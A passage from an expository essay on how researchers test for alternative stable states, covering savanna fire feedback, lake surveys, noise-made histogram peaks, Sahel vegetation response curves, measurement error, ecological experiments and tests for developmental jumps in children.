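Defenders of the two-state interpretation can also point to a mechanism. Abbott and Dakos agree that bistability is the likely explanation for two peaks if a well-tested model of the particular system has two stable states. In savannas the mechanism is fire, which spreads through grass and kills young trees. On a square grid where fire passes only between adjacent cells, it can cross the whole grid only if at least about 59 per cent of the cells can burn. If the remaining cells are trees, fire should stop spreading widely above about 41 per cent tree cover. Wuyts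 and colleagues report that most burning in their data occurs below about 40 per cent tree cover. This is good evidence of a feedback between fire and tree cover, but a feedback doesn't guarantee two stable states across a whole landscape. Wuyts and colleagues argue that earlier models and data agreed partly because both were biased in the same direction, the models by leaving out spread between sites and the data analyses by leaving out differences in conditions other than rainfall.

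Shallow lakes have long been the most widely accepted example of two stable states, but the multi-year averages in the survey of 902 lakes pointed to a steady response to nutrients instead. Lakes had seemed bistable partly because they change slowly. Removing the fish that eat zooplankton can clear a murky lake, because zooplankton eat algae. Ecologists took the clear water as evidence of a second stable state, but later monitoring showed that the lakes typically became murky again over five to ten years unless nutrient levels also fell. Fish populations, buried seeds and sediment can all delay a lake's response to changes in nutrient levels for years.

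Some lakes in the survey also stayed far from the general trend even when their data were averaged over five years. Differences in conditions between lakes can explain this. For example, a lake with little algae for its phosphorus level may be short of nitrogen.

The survey is strong evidence against bistability as a general rule for shallow lakes, but it could have missed a milder or rarer form. In its main simulation of bistable lakes, the murky state had more than three times as much chlorophyll as the clear state at the same nutrient level, so its tests were calibrated on a large difference. Only 27 lakes had enough data for a five-year average at intermediate nutrient levels, where the theory predicts two states will mainly occur.

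### Peaks made by noise

Noise can create two peaks even if all the systems share the same conditions and have had unlimited time to settle. Consider a state x between −1 and 1 that follows

dx = −x dt + s√(1 − x²) dW

The first term always pulls x towards 0, which is the only stable state without noise. The noise is strongest at 0 and fades to nothing at −1 and 1. (The equation uses the Itô convention, under which the strength of each random kick depends on x just before the kick.)

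Let f(x) be the pull and g(x) the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. Ross, Laitinen and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations*, an earlier version of the study of short records, give the long-run density as

p(x) ∝ (1/g(x)) exp(2∫ f(x)/g(x) dx)

Here f(x) = −x and g(x) = s²(1 − x²). Twice the integral of f/g is (1/s²) ln(1 − x²), so the exponential equals (1 − x²) to the power 1/s². Dividing by g lowers the power by one:

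p(x) ∝ (1 − x²)^(1/s² − 1)

If s² is less than 1, the exponent is positive and the density has one peak, at 0. If s² is 1, the density is flat. If s² is greater than 1, the exponent is negative, so the density peaks at both edges and is lowest at the stable state.

| s² | Density proportional to | Share between −0.5 and 0.5 | Share beyond −0.9 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 − x² | 69% | 1.5% |
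| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 1/√(1 − x²) | 33% | 29% |

Strong noise quickly moves systems out of the middle. Near the edges, the noise is too weak to move them much, so they return only as fast as the pull brings them back. If the pull were the same but the noise were constant, the density would be proportional to exp(−x²/s²), which has a single peak at 0 for any s.

Changing the scale can sometimes remove the false peaks. In this example, the noise in arcsin x has constant strength, and the distribution of arcsin x has two peaks only when s² is greater than 2. With s² = 1.5, the same data have two peaks in x and one in arcsin x. The arcsine transformation that Hirota et al. applied to tree cover might protect against this error, but only if the noise in tree cover varies in a similar way. Checking this requires repeated measurements of the same sites.

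*Tipping elements in the human intestinal ecosystem* (2014) made such measurements for gut bacteria. It reported that certain groups of bacteria tend to be either rare or abundant in a given person. The study called this only indirect evidence for two stable states, since diet or other differences between people could also produce two peaks. It then examined repeat samples from 78 people and found larger changes over time in those with intermediate levels, which it took as a sign that these levels were less stable. But noise that is strongest in the middle would also produce larger changes there, as it does in the equation above, where the middle is the stable state.

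Ross and colleagues used repeat samples from 39 people, taken at short enough intervals to separate the pull from the noise. They classed four of 62 groups of bacteria as bistable. Three groups from the 2014 list, including *Dialister*, appeared to have only one stable state even though their distributions had two peaks. Those three results are uncertain because the method missed some bistable systems even in favourable simulations.

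Noise can also create two peaks if the good or bad conditions it produces persist for a while. *Fluctuating environments are sufficient to drive substantial variability in species abundance across locations* (Henderson and Tiffeau-Mayer, 2026) models a species in two patches, with individuals migrating between them at a rate set by M. Neither patch is better on average, so without noise the populations become equal. With noise, conditions in each patch vary independently and last for a typical time of 1/λ.

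If the noise has no memory, the logarithm of the ratio between the two populations has a single peak, at equality. With memory, it has two peaks when the noise intensity D is large enough:

D/M > (λ/M + 1)² / (2λ/M)

For M = 0.1 and λ = 1, the right side is about 6. At D = 10, the left side is 100, and one patch has about 70 times as many individuals as the other at the peaks, according to the formula. Either patch can be fuller, and they occasionally swap. In the limit where conditions never change, the model becomes a collection of patches with permanently different growth rates, and unequal conditions produce the two peaks.

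### Two stable states behind one peak

The opposite error is to conclude from a single peak that a system has only one stable state. The method in *The absence of alternative stable states in vegetation cover of northeastern India* depends on this inference. It compares the distribution of vegetation cover at different values of the driver, on the assumption that there are two peaks wherever two stable states exist.

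A bistable system may show only one peak because one valley is much deeper than the other. At a = 0.3, the cubic equation still has stable states at −0.79 and 1.13. But with s = 0.5, the long-run density at the upper state is about 114 times the density at the lower one. Only about 1.2 per cent of systems are in the lower basin at any moment, which is two or three in a sample of 200. A histogram would probably show one peak and a few outliers, which an ecologist might well discard as errors.

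Weak noise can also hide a second state. In Abbott and Dakos's simulations, runs with little noise tended to stay near one stable state throughout, so their distributions had one peak even when competition was strong enough for two stable states. Ross and colleagues show that noise can also fill in the trough between the peaks if it is strongest near the stable states, because it spreads out the systems that would otherwise gather there. *A Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Modeling Approaches for Biochemical Reaction Systems* reports that researchers have observed bistable systems whose distributions have a single peak.

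## Measuring growth as a function of the present state

Measuring the same sites twice shows how each one changed, which a histogram does not. Ecologists can then plot a *response curve* of the average change over the next interval for each present value of the state.

For the cubic equation and a very short interval, the response curve is simply dx/dt plotted against x. The table compares the bistable equation with the steep but continuous one, both at a = 0:

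| State x | dx/dt with two stable states (x − x³) | dx/dt with one stable state (−0.05x − x³) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.88 | 3.45 |
| −0.5 | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| 1.5 | −1.88 | −3.45 |

The growth curve falls through zero at a stable equilibrium and rises through zero at an unstable one. Two stable states must have an unstable threshold between them, so growth must be negative just below the threshold, positive just above it and negative again near the top. A curve that falls throughout crosses zero only once, so it can have only one stable state.

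Positive feedback alone is not enough to produce two stable states. Suppose each unit of vegetation grows at a rate of 0.1 + 0.2ρ − 0.3ρ², where ρ is the density. This rate rises with density at first, from 0.10 on nearly bare land to 0.13 at a density of one third. But it is positive at every density below 1, so any site with some vegetation ends up at a density of 1.

The response curve correctly shows a single stable state in the earlier example where noise alone made two peaks. The average change there was −x, which crosses zero only once, however strong the noise is.

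### Pixels and patches in the Sahel

In *Empirical analysis of vegetation dynamics and the possibility of a catastrophic desertification*, Weissmann, Kent and colleagues (2017) applied this test to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. They used Landsat images from 1999, 2002 and 2015, with pixels 30 metres across, and reported a study area of 2.5 million square kilometres. Their supplement lists about 405 million pixels for the comparison of 1999 with 2002, which is a very large sample but covers only about 365,000 square kilometres.

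They measured vegetation density with a satellite index of greenness, using images taken between mid-September and mid-October. For each pixel they kept the greenest reading from that month, to avoid clouds and fill gaps. They then calculated

local response = (αρ(t+1) − ρ(t)) / ρ(t)

Here ρ(t) is a pixel's density in one census and ρ(t+1) is its density in the next. The factor α, the average density in the first census divided by the average in the second, removes changes common to the whole area. For example, if the average falls from 0.20 to 0.16, α is 1.25, and a pixel that stays at 0.20 has a local response of 0.25.

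Weissmann and colleagues plotted the local response against the initial density for each 50-millimetre band of annual rainfall between 100 and 1,000 millimetres. In almost every band, the response fell steadily as density rose, so sparse pixels gained relative to the average and dense pixels lost. The exception was a weak positive feedback between 850 and 900 millimetres from 1999 to 2002, which disappeared in the next interval. Taken at face value, these curves are inconsistent with two stable states.

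Patches of vegetation behaved differently. Weissmann and colleagues defined a patch as a group of connected pixels above a chosen density, and matched patches between censuses with a tracking algorithm. At least among small and medium-sized patches, larger ones were more likely to grow at every density threshold they tried.

The idea behind the patch test comes from freezing water, where small grains of ice melt and large ones grow. If small patches of vegetation tend to shrink and large ones tend to grow, an abrupt shift is possible. But Weissmann and colleagues divided each patch's chance of growing by the chance for a single pixel, to remove the effect of good and bad years, so their result shows that medium-sized patches were more likely to grow than single pixels, but not which sizes would grow or shrink under steady conditions. In most rainfall bands, this relative chance fell again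 for the largest patches, which fits a gradual transition better than an abrupt one.

From 1999 to 2002, the histogram for areas with 550 to 600 millimetres of rainfall went from two peaks to one, while the histogram for 800 to 850 millimetres went from one peak to two. The number of peaks had no apparent connection with the response of either pixels or patches.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers stable states from a single image, since the number of stable states is unlikely to change in three years. But greenness in one month depends on that season's rain and includes grass as well as trees. Tree cover changes more slowly, so its histogram should be steadier.

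### A model with both results

To explain how pixels and patches could respond in opposite ways, Weissmann and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 by 100 sites with the equation

∂ρ/∂t = D∇²ρ − aρ + bρ² − cρ³ + noise

The first term spreads vegetation from dense sites to sparser neighbours. The others represent losses, positive feedback and crowding. With a = 174.5, b = 40 and c = 1.6, an isolated site without noise has stable states at densities of 0 and 19.4, separated by a threshold at 5.6.

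The noise represents chance births and deaths. After every two time steps, the simulation replaces each site's density with a random whole number whose expected value is that density. The noise is strong compared with local growth. At a density of 12, growth adds about 1.8 between draws, while the standard deviation of each draw is about 3.5.

In this simulation, the local response fell throughout and larger patches were more likely to grow, as in the Sahel, so the two findings are compatible. But Weissmann and colleagues also state that local dynamics have alternative stable states if and only if the local response falls below zero and then rises above it. The simulation is a counterexample because its equation has two stable states but its measured response curve never rises.

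Weissmann and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism and don't know which parameter values produce the combination. Spread between neighbouring sites probably contributes, since it lowers density at sites that are denser than their surroundings and raises it at sparser ones. They also can't say whether the Sahel would change gradually or abruptly. In this model, strong noise makes the transition to bare land continuous and reversible, while weak noise leaves a tipping point. They think the Sahel is more likely to match the strong-noise case.

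### Feedback from fire

Two other studies find feedback strong enough for alternative stable states, though neither measures a whole response curve. In *Fire forbids fifty-fifty forest*, van Nes, Staal and colleagues (2018) measured how often land burns at each level of tree cover by matching tree cover in 2001 with satellite records of fire from 2002 to 2010, at about 500,000 points across the tropics. The yearly chance of fire rose sharply below about 40 per cent tree cover. This pattern held on every continent and at different levels of rainfall, although fires were much rarer in South America than in Africa.

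The rest of the argument is a model:

dT/dt = (g(T) − m(T))T

Here T is tree cover as a share of the maximum, g is growth per unit of tree cover, and m is the loss to fire. Van Nes and colleagues assumed that g declines steadily to zero as the canopy closes and that m is proportional to the chance of fire. They took only the chance of fire from data.

The loss curve drops steeply near 40 per cent cover, while the growth curve slopes gently. If they cross there, they form an unstable equilibrium, because fire destroys more than grows back when there are slightly fewer trees, and growth exceeds losses when there are slightly more. van Nes and colleagues infer that cover between about 30 and 60 per cent is unstable. The model kept its two stable states when they varied the growth rate fivefold and tried several shapes for both curves.

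This is good evidence for one part of the mechanism. But if trees always regrow faster than fires kill them, closed forest is the only stable state. Finding out whether they do requires measuring both growth and mortality. The fire curve also compares different places, so some of its steepness may come from local conditions that both encourage fire and limit trees.

Simple models of fire spread provide less support than they seem to. On a square grid, they give a threshold of about 41 per cent tree cover, which is close to the observed value, but van Nes and colleagues found that other grids and shapes of tree cover gave thresholds from 30 to 70 per cent.

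### Feedback between trees of the same kind

In *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types*, Zou, Zohner and colleagues (2024) measured tree growth and death. They defined a forest plot's state as the share of its trees that were evergreen rather than deciduous (shedding all their leaves for part of the year). They used 45,276 plots in the mainland United States that foresters had measured twice, about five years apart, and left out plantations and recently harvested plots.

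Trees did better in forests dominated by their own type. In evergreen forest, evergreen trees grew 43 per cent faster than deciduous trees and had a 17 per cent higher chance of survival. In deciduous forest, deciduous trees grew 4 per cent faster and had a 14 per cent higher chance of survival. The number of new trees of each type was four to seven times higher where that type dominated. These figures control for climate, terrain, human activity, tree size and how crowded the plot was.

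The recruitment figure is the hardest to interpret. If the number of new trees were simply proportional to the number of parents, raising a type's share from 10 to 90 per cent would produce nine times as many recruits, yet the share would not tend to change. Zou and colleagues tried to remove this effect by including the trunk area of each type in the statistical model. But the model also includes total trunk area and the evergreen share, and any two of these determine the third, so separating their effects depends on the shapes of the fitted curves.

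Unrecorded differences between sites are a larger problem. In the earlier example, each site has one stable state, at −1 for half of the sites and at 1 for the other half. Nearly all the sites observed at x = 0.5 belong to the upper group, so on average they rise at a speed of 0.5. Nearly all those at −0.5 belong to the lower group, and they fall at the same speed. The combined response curve is therefore negative between −1 and 0, positive between 0 and 1, and negative again beyond 1, which is the shape that bistability requires, even though no site is bistable.

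Soil could have this effect in the forest data. Zou and colleagues did not control for nine soil-related variables, including acidity and nitrogen, because trees alter the soil, and this may be how the feedback works. Controlling for soil could have removed a real effect. But soils also differ for reasons unrelated to the present trees, such as the underlying rock. On naturally acidic ground, evergreens may be both more common and more successful even if neither causes the other.

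Zou and colleagues used the fitted growth, survival and recruitment rates to simulate 2,000 years of forest change. The simulated plots started with every mixture of evergreen and deciduous trees, and most ended up dominated by one type. When they removed the feedback, evergreens took over. With feedback, the simulations also showed hysteresis, since at the same temperature those that started mostly evergreen ended with more evergreen forest than those that started mostly deciduous.

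These runs show that the estimated feedback is strong enough to maintain two states. They are not independent evidence that the feedback is real, because any error in the five-year rates carries over into the simulations.

Unrecorded differences can't explain the falling curves in the Sahel, because they push the response curve the other way. Weissmann and colleagues similarly argue that regional differences would not hide a positive local feedback.

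### Separating drift from noise

The *drift* of a noisy system is its average change per unit of time. The squared changes give the strength of the noise. Suppose four systems start at x = 0.5 and change by 0.20, −0.10, 0.15 and −0.05 over a tenth of a unit of time. The average change is 0.05, so the drift is 0.5 per unit of time. The average squared change is about 0.019, so the noise adds a variance of about 0.19 per unit of time. Repeating the calculation at other starting values gives one curve for the drift and another for the noise.

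This simple method needs a lot of data because each range of starting values needs enough observations of its own. An earlier study of algae in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, used 60,000 readings taken about two and a half minutes apart. Ross and colleagues obtained similar curves from 50 of those readings, grouped into ten short records.

They saved data by assuming that drift and noise vary smoothly with the state, so that each observation also provides information about nearby values. For a starting state x and a short interval Δt, their model treats the change as a draw from a normal distribution:

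Δx ~ Normal(mean f(x)Δt, variance g(x)Δt)

Here f is the drift and g is the noise variance per unit of time. The program generates many pairs of f and g curves that are compatible with the data and counts how many times each drift curve crosses zero from positive to negative. If 80 per cent of the drift curves cross this way twice, the estimated probability of two stable states is 80 per cent. This estimate is more informative than a single best curve, which may have an extra crossing by chance.

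The method can still fail to separate drift from noise when data are sparse. Systems may stay near a stable state because the pull towards it is strong or because the noise there is weak, and a few short records may not be enough to tell which. Ross and colleagues found that such models tend to underestimate the noise near stable states and overestimate it near the threshold.

The model also assumes that all records follow the same dynamics. For gut bacteria, this means treating different people as copies of one system. If people have permanently different normal levels, the combined drift curve can show a false threshold, as it can for sites with different conditions. Some of the bacteria that Ross and colleagues classed as bistable may therefore have a single stable level in each person.

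A drift curve also assumes that one number is enough to predict the average change. This assumption fails for populations that cycle, because a prey population of a given size may be growing at one time and shrinking at another. Säterberg and McCann (2021) proposed a test for such systems in *Detecting alternative attractors in ecosystem dynamics*. The test checks whether data from one period predict that period better than data from another period do. In simulations, it worked well if at least one period had cycles or other internally driven changes. It had little power to distinguish noisy fluctuations around two stable points, and needed long records even in the most favourable of those cases.

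### Regression to the mean

Measurement errors and the gap between measurements cause problems in nearly every attempt to estimate drift from real data. *Estimation of Kramers-Moyal coefficients at low sampling rates* (2011) names both as the major difficulties. Measurement error is especially troublesome here because it can look like negative feedback.

Suppose the vegetation doesn't change between two censuses, but each reading contains a random error. Many of the pixels with the highest first readings will have had positive errors. Their second readings have new errors that average zero, so as a group these pixels appear to decline. Similarly, the pixels with the lowest first readings appear to grow. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

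The size of the effect depends on the *reliability* r, which is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from true differences. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, a pixel with a first reading of y has an expected second reading of m + r(y − m), where m is the average. Subtracting y gives

expected change = −(1 − r)(y − m)

With r = 0.5, a pixel that reads 20 points above the average will, on average, read 10 points lower the next time. So the response curve is a falling straight line even though the pixels have not really changed.

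Freckleton, Watkinson and colleagues (2006) warn in *Census error and the detection of density dependence* that tests for a negative relationship between population growth and population size are prone to this error. The local response in the Sahel study has the same weakness. Dividing by the first reading also changes the false curve to (1 − r)(m/y − 1). With r = 0.5, pixels whose first reading is a quarter of the average appear to grow by 150 per cent, while those at twice the average appear to shrink by 25 per cent. The false curve is steep at low densities and then flattens. Weissmann and colleagues report this kind of shape in some of their real curves.

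They also reported a correlation of about 0.5 between a pixel's density in one census and the next. They took this as a sign that the interval was suitable, since the pixels had changed substantially but still partly reflected their earlier state. But vegetation that hadn't changed at all would give the same correlation if its density were measured with a reliability of 0.5.

More generally, the correlation between readings is the reliability, r, multiplied by the correlation between true values. If r is 0.8, a measured correlation of 0.5 implies a true correlation of 0.625. If the spread of values is the same in both censuses, the measured response has a slope of −0.5 and the true response a slope of −0.375, so most of the negative response is real. If r is 0.5, the same measured correlation implies a true correlation of 1, and measurement error accounts for all of the negative response.

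If pixels moved steadily away from their original state and the readings were accurate, the correlation should be lower over the 13 years from 2002 to 2015 than over the three years from 1999 to 2002. In the supplement by Weissmann and colleagues, it was lower over the longer interval in all but one of the rainfall bands below 700 millimetres, but at least as high in the six wetter bands. Between 800 and 850 millimetres, for example, it was 0.50 over three years and 0.58 over thirteen. Much of the difference between the 1999 and 2002 images was therefore probably temporary, caused by reading errors or by that season's weather.

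Another check uses the histograms. When nothing changes and the errors are normal with a constant variance v, a result known as Tweedie's formula gives

expected change = v × (slope of log p at y)

where p is the density of the first readings. This has the same form as the relationship between drift and density in potential analysis, so the response curve adds nothing to the histogram. It rises through zero wherever the histogram has a trough. For example, suppose that half of the pixels are permanently at −1 and half permanently at 1. If r is above 0.5, the readings have two peaks and the response curve has the bistable shape, although no pixel ever moves. If r is 0.5 or lower, the trough disappears and the curve falls throughout.

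In the Sahel band between 550 and 600 millimetres, the readings from 1999 had two peaks. If regression to the mean from constant errors were the only cause of apparent change, the response curve should have risen through zero between those peaks, but it fell throughout. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the negative response in the Sahel, but real changes or more complicated errors must also have contributed, unless smoothing removed a slight rise.

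Measurement error may also have contributed to the patch result. An isolated green pixel is more likely than a large green patch to be a misreading, so it is more likely to disappear from the next image. Small patches would then seem to do worse than larger ones even without feedback.

The best remedy for measurement error is to measure the same sites more than once in the same season, since differences between those readings are mostly error. *The effects of environmental perturbation and measurement error* (2008) recommends repeating population counts in at least some years, and finds little benefit in extending a record beyond 10 or 20 years. For data without repeated measurements, *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* describes how to calculate the amount of error that would produce the observed slope without any real feedback. Statistical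 models can also estimate the error and the dynamics together, but *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data* shows that they can't always separate the two unless the analyst makes assumptions about the size of one of them.

### Choosing the interval and the scale

Measurement error distorts estimates of growth more when the interval between readings is short, because real changes shrink with the interval and errors don't. With a reliability of 0.9 and readings 0.1 units of time apart, error adds a false pull toward the mean of (1 − 0.9)/0.1 = 1 per unit of time, which is as strong as the real pull in dx/dt = −x.

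A long interval creates the opposite problem. Lade (2009), in *Finite sampling interval effects in Kramers-Moyal analysis*, worked out the effect for a system with a pull of −kx. When the readings are a time τ apart, the estimated drift is

−(x/τ)(1 − e^(−kτ))

With k = 1, the slope is −0.63 when τ = 1 and −0.20 when τ = 5, instead of −1. Lade's rule of thumb is to be cautious once τ reaches 1/k, the time a disturbance takes to die out.

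For a bistable system, the distortion can change the conclusion. Suppose readings of the cubic equation, with a = 0 and s = 0.5, are 300 units apart, about nine times the average wait to cross between basins. Most systems have crossed several times by the second reading, so it is almost unrelated to the first. The average second reading is 0 whatever the first reading x was, so the average change is −x. Plotted against x, this is a straight falling line that crosses zero only once, even though the system is bistable. Corrections for long intervals exist, but *Extended Kramers-Moyal analysis applied to optical trapping* (2012) shows that its own correction fails once the interval is so long that the information is almost lost.

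This applies to part of the Sahel data. Between 350 and 400 millimetres of rainfall, the correlation between the 2002 and 2015 readings was −0.005. Any two unrelated sets of readings would produce a falling curve, so the curve for that rainfall band and interval is not evidence against two stable states. The correlation between the 1999 and 2002 readings in the same band was 0.27, which is still low.

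Ross and colleagues suggest a way to choose the interval between readings before fitting anything. They estimate how long noise alone would take to carry the system across its observed range by dividing the square of that range by the average squared change per unit of time. In their simulations, they could best detect two stable states when readings were between a hundredth and a tenth of this time apart. For the gut data, they dropped every gap longer than 45 days, which reduced the sample from 128 people to 39.

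Weissmann and colleagues also repeated their analysis with squares up to 480 metres across and again found a negative local response. Each of the largest squares contains 256 pixels, so averaging should remove most of any error that is independent from pixel to pixel. This result is their best evidence that the negative response is real. But averaging doesn't remove errors caused by haze or differences in image date, which affect many neighbouring pixels at once.

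Fire may produce feedback only over areas large enough for it to spread, so the absence of feedback in a 30-metre pixel doesn't rule it out across a landscape. The Sahel analysis also stops at 1,000 millimetres of rain a year, roughly where Staver and colleagues found that forest and savanna begin to overlap. Its negative result therefore applies only to the edge of the desert, because the analysis didn't cover the tropical forests further south.

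## Perturbation and hysteresis tests on ecosystems and on children's test scores

Researchers get response curves by watching systems change on their own. An experimenter can also choose the starting state, disturb the system, or raise and lower the driver. Ecologists have done this with ponds, salt marshes and laboratory cultures. Psychologists have borrowed some of the same tests to find out whether children acquire abilities in jumps. This psychological work is a useful precedent for AI because its data are also mostly test scores.

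### Three interventions

One test is to start similar systems in different states under the same conditions. With a = 0, solutions of the cubic equation that start at −0.2 and 0.2 move apart and settle at −1 and 1. Solutions of the steep but continuous equation, dx/dt = a − 0.05x − x³, settle at 0 wherever they start.

In a perturbation test, researchers push a system once and then leave it alone. With a = 0, a bistable system resting at 1 returns there after a push down to 0.2, but a push to −0.2 sends it to −1. Recovery doesn't rule out a second stable state, because the push may have been too weak.

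Both tests can mislead an experimenter who stops too early. Two copies of the steep equation that start at 0.5 and −0.5 are still at 0.23 and −0.23 after 5 units of time, and at 0.15 and −0.15 after 10. They look like two states, though both are approaching 0. The driver must also be in the range where the bistable equation has two stable states. At a = 0.5 it has only one, so every copy converges to it.

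A hysteresis test raises the driver, lowers it again and compares the values at which the system switches. Any system that responds with a delay will show a gap between these values, so the speed of the sweep matters. For example, a system with one stable state might follow dx/dt = a − x, where the driver a rises and then falls by 0.1 per unit of time. The state x lags behind a by 0.1, so it passes zero when a is 0.1 on the way up and −0.1 on the way down. Halving the speed halves this false gap. In the bistable cubic equation without noise, slowing the sweep never shrinks the gap below 0.77, the distance between the two tipping points.

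A sweep can also be too slow if the system is noisy. Van der Maas warns in the textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology* (2024) that strong noise makes a system jump early, which reduces or removes the hysteresis. With s = 0.5, for example, the cubic equation crosses between basins so often that a sweep lasting thousands of units would show almost no gap. The experimenter has to hold each step long enough for the system to settle, but not so long that noise moves it between basins.

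### Results from ecology

Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed ecological experiments published by 2004 and found 35 that used one of these three designs or a fourth, in which identically treated copies end up in different states by chance. They accepted contrasting states as stable only if the states lasted long enough for new individuals to replace all the original ones, a time they estimated from the life span of the longest-lived species in the experiment.

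| Design | Alternative stable states | No alternative stable states | Unsuitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting states | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Perturbation | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Driver raised and lowered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance divergence of identical copies | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 14 |

Most of the 14 unsuitable experiments were too short. Of the remaining 21, 13 showed alternative stable states and 8 (38 per cent) did not. Six of the 13 positive experiments had minor flaws, which Schröder and colleagues excused because other studies of the same systems supported the results and most of these experiments had lasted several turnovers. The results show that bistability often fails to appear even in systems that someone thought worth testing. Ecologists don't choose these systems at random, however, so the 38 per cent is not an estimate of how many ecosystems lack a second stable state.

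The only conclusive hysteresis test used baker's yeast. Such a test takes a long time, but Schröder and colleagues point out that setting the driver to different values in separate units can't reveal hysteresis.

Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, but only three of the nine conclusive field experiments did. If experiments in both settings were equally likely to find them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time. One explanation is that laboratory cultures are artificial, often combining a few species that don't normally live together in conditions much steadier than those outdoors. Another is that alternative states are harder to detect in the field. The organisms also differed. Laboratory studies mostly used plankton, insects and single-celled organisms, while field studies used longer-lived ones. Schröder and colleagues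 saw no biological reason why a long life should prevent bistability, and did not settle which explanation is right.

The turnover rule is hard to meet for the ecosystems in the tree-cover debate, because a forest experiment would have to continue until every original tree had died. But a weaker rule would accept many transients as stable states. In Paine's seashore experiments, for example, removing a predator allowed its prey to grow to sizes that had been missing, and the distribution of prey sizes then had two peaks. Schröder and colleagues classed this as a transient because no new animals would reach the larger sizes after the predator returned.

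A test can also give a negative result because it was run at the wrong level of the driver. Chase started pond communities with different ratios of predators to prey, and they settled into different states only when the ponds were moderately productive, so an experiment at only high or low productivity would have found no second state. Schröder and colleagues consider weak perturbations a less likely explanation for the negative results, because most experimenters removed the predators or competitors completely.

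### Eight signs of a jump in development

The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children's thinking develops in distinct stages. His standard example was *conservation*, the understanding that pouring a liquid into a narrower glass doesn't change its amount. Younger children usually say that the glass with the higher level contains more. Many psychologists later rejected the idea of stages, partly because nobody had clear criteria for telling a jump from fast but gradual learning.

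In 1992 Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed taking the criteria from *catastrophe theory*, a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways in which smooth changes in a driver can produce jumps. The theory had suffered a backlash in economics, though *Resilience, tipping points, and hysteresis* describes its later return to favour. Their model, the *cusp*, has two drivers:

dx/dt = a + cx − x³

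With c = 1, this is the bistable cubic equation, and with c = −0.05 it is the steep but continuous one. The first driver, a, pushes the state up or down, and the second, c, determines whether jumps are possible. Tipping points exist only when c is positive, at a = ±2(c/3)^(3/2), which is ±0.385 for c = 1.

Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, list eight signs of a jump, which they took from earlier work by the physicist Robert Gilmore:

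| Sign | Meaning | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | Low and high scores are both common | Static |
| Inaccessible middle | Scores between the peaks are absent or very rare | Static |
| Sudden jump | One child's score moves from low to high without settling in between | Dynamical |
| Hysteresis | The score switches up and down at different values of the driver | Dynamical |
| Divergence | As c increases, children who started out almost alike end up far apart | Dynamical |
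| Anomalous variance | Behaviour becomes more variable near the transition | Either |
| Divergence of linear response | A small disturbance causes an unusually large swing | Dynamical |
| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes longer near the transition | Dynamical |

Psychologists usually test for an inaccessible middle by counting intermediate scores, which is a static measure. Showing that the middle is unstable would require bringing a child to an intermediate score and watching what happens.

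Critical slowing down occurs because the pull back to a stable state weakens as that state approaches its tipping point. In the cubic equation, a small disturbance to the lower state takes 0.5 units of time to shrink to 37 per cent of its size at a = 0, 1.2 units at a = 0.3, and 5.3 units at a = 0.38. The weaker pull also causes anomalous variance, because it lets random disturbances build up.

Van der Maas and Molenaar treated two peaks and a sudden jump as necessary but not sufficient for a true discontinuity, and thought that, for conservation, each of the other signs was sufficient. But critical slowing down is not sufficient. In the steep but continuous equation, the same recovery takes 0.34 time units at a = 1 and 20 at a = 0, nearly sixty times as long, although the system never jumps. If the noise is weak, its variance also rises about sixtyfold. Slow recovery is therefore evidence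 that the response is steep, but not that a stable state is about to disappear. In a later textbook, van der Maas wrote more cautiously that no single sign is enough but that several together are compelling.

Test scores add another problem, because a child who is right half of the time will give the most inconsistent answers under almost any theory. The variance of a six-item score is 1.5 if the chance of success on each item is 50 per cent, but 0.54 if it is 10 or 90 per cent. Van der Maas and Molenaar recognised that variance depends on the score, so they looked for unusual strategies instead.

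### Testing the same children repeatedly

To look for jumps, van der Maas and Molenaar put computers in four classrooms and gave 101 children, aged 6 to 10 at the start, a conservation test 11 times over seven months. During the study, 31 of the children used both a conserving strategy and the simple rule of choosing the higher level. The scores of 24 of these children rose sharply between two sessions about three weeks apart.

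Van der Maas and Molenaar aligned the 24 records at the moment of the rise and found that a step fitted them much better than a straight line. This comparison is biased towards the step, because they had selected children whose scores rose sharply and then aligned the rises. They accept that very fast continuous learning could also explain the records. The strongest individual case is a child who switched from consistently wrong to consistently right answers during a pause of about 30 seconds in one session.

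Some children also used an intermediate strategy, answering "equal" even when the amounts were different. Children who changed rules accounted for 15 of the 27 uses of this strategy, and seven of them used it just before they began to answer correctly. This suggests they were applying a newly discovered idea too widely, which fits Piaget's view that children construct new rules. This pattern doesn't show whether the old and new rules were both stable at the same time.

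In *Indicators of discontinuous change in the development of analogical reasoning*, Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom (1997) looked for five of the signs in 80 children aged six to eight, who took a geometric-analogies test eight times in six months. In a typical problem, the children had to find the shape that relates to a small circle as a large triangle relates to a small triangle. The evidence was strong for two peaks but weaker for an inaccessible middle. Children in transition showed sudden jumps, and near the jump they temporarily became slower and less consistent. Hosenfeld and colleagues interpreted this as a change of strategy.

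Hosenfeld and colleagues interpreted the longer solution times as critical slowing down, but solution time is only a stand-in for recovery time. Nobody disturbed the children and measured how long they took to return to their usual performance. A child trying an unfamiliar method would probably take longer and make inconsistent mistakes anyway. The tests were also nearly four weeks apart on average, which left plenty of time for gradual learning.

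Van der Maas describes a cleaner way to tell a jump from fast gradual change, which is to stop the driver, a, while the state, x, is still moving. In the cubic equation, if a stops at 0.40 when x has reached 0, x still rises to 1.16. In the steep equation, if a slowly rises to 0 and stops, x stays near 0. Experimenters can't stop a child's development partway, so psychologists used the difficulty of the questions, which they could control.

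### A hysteresis test in one sitting

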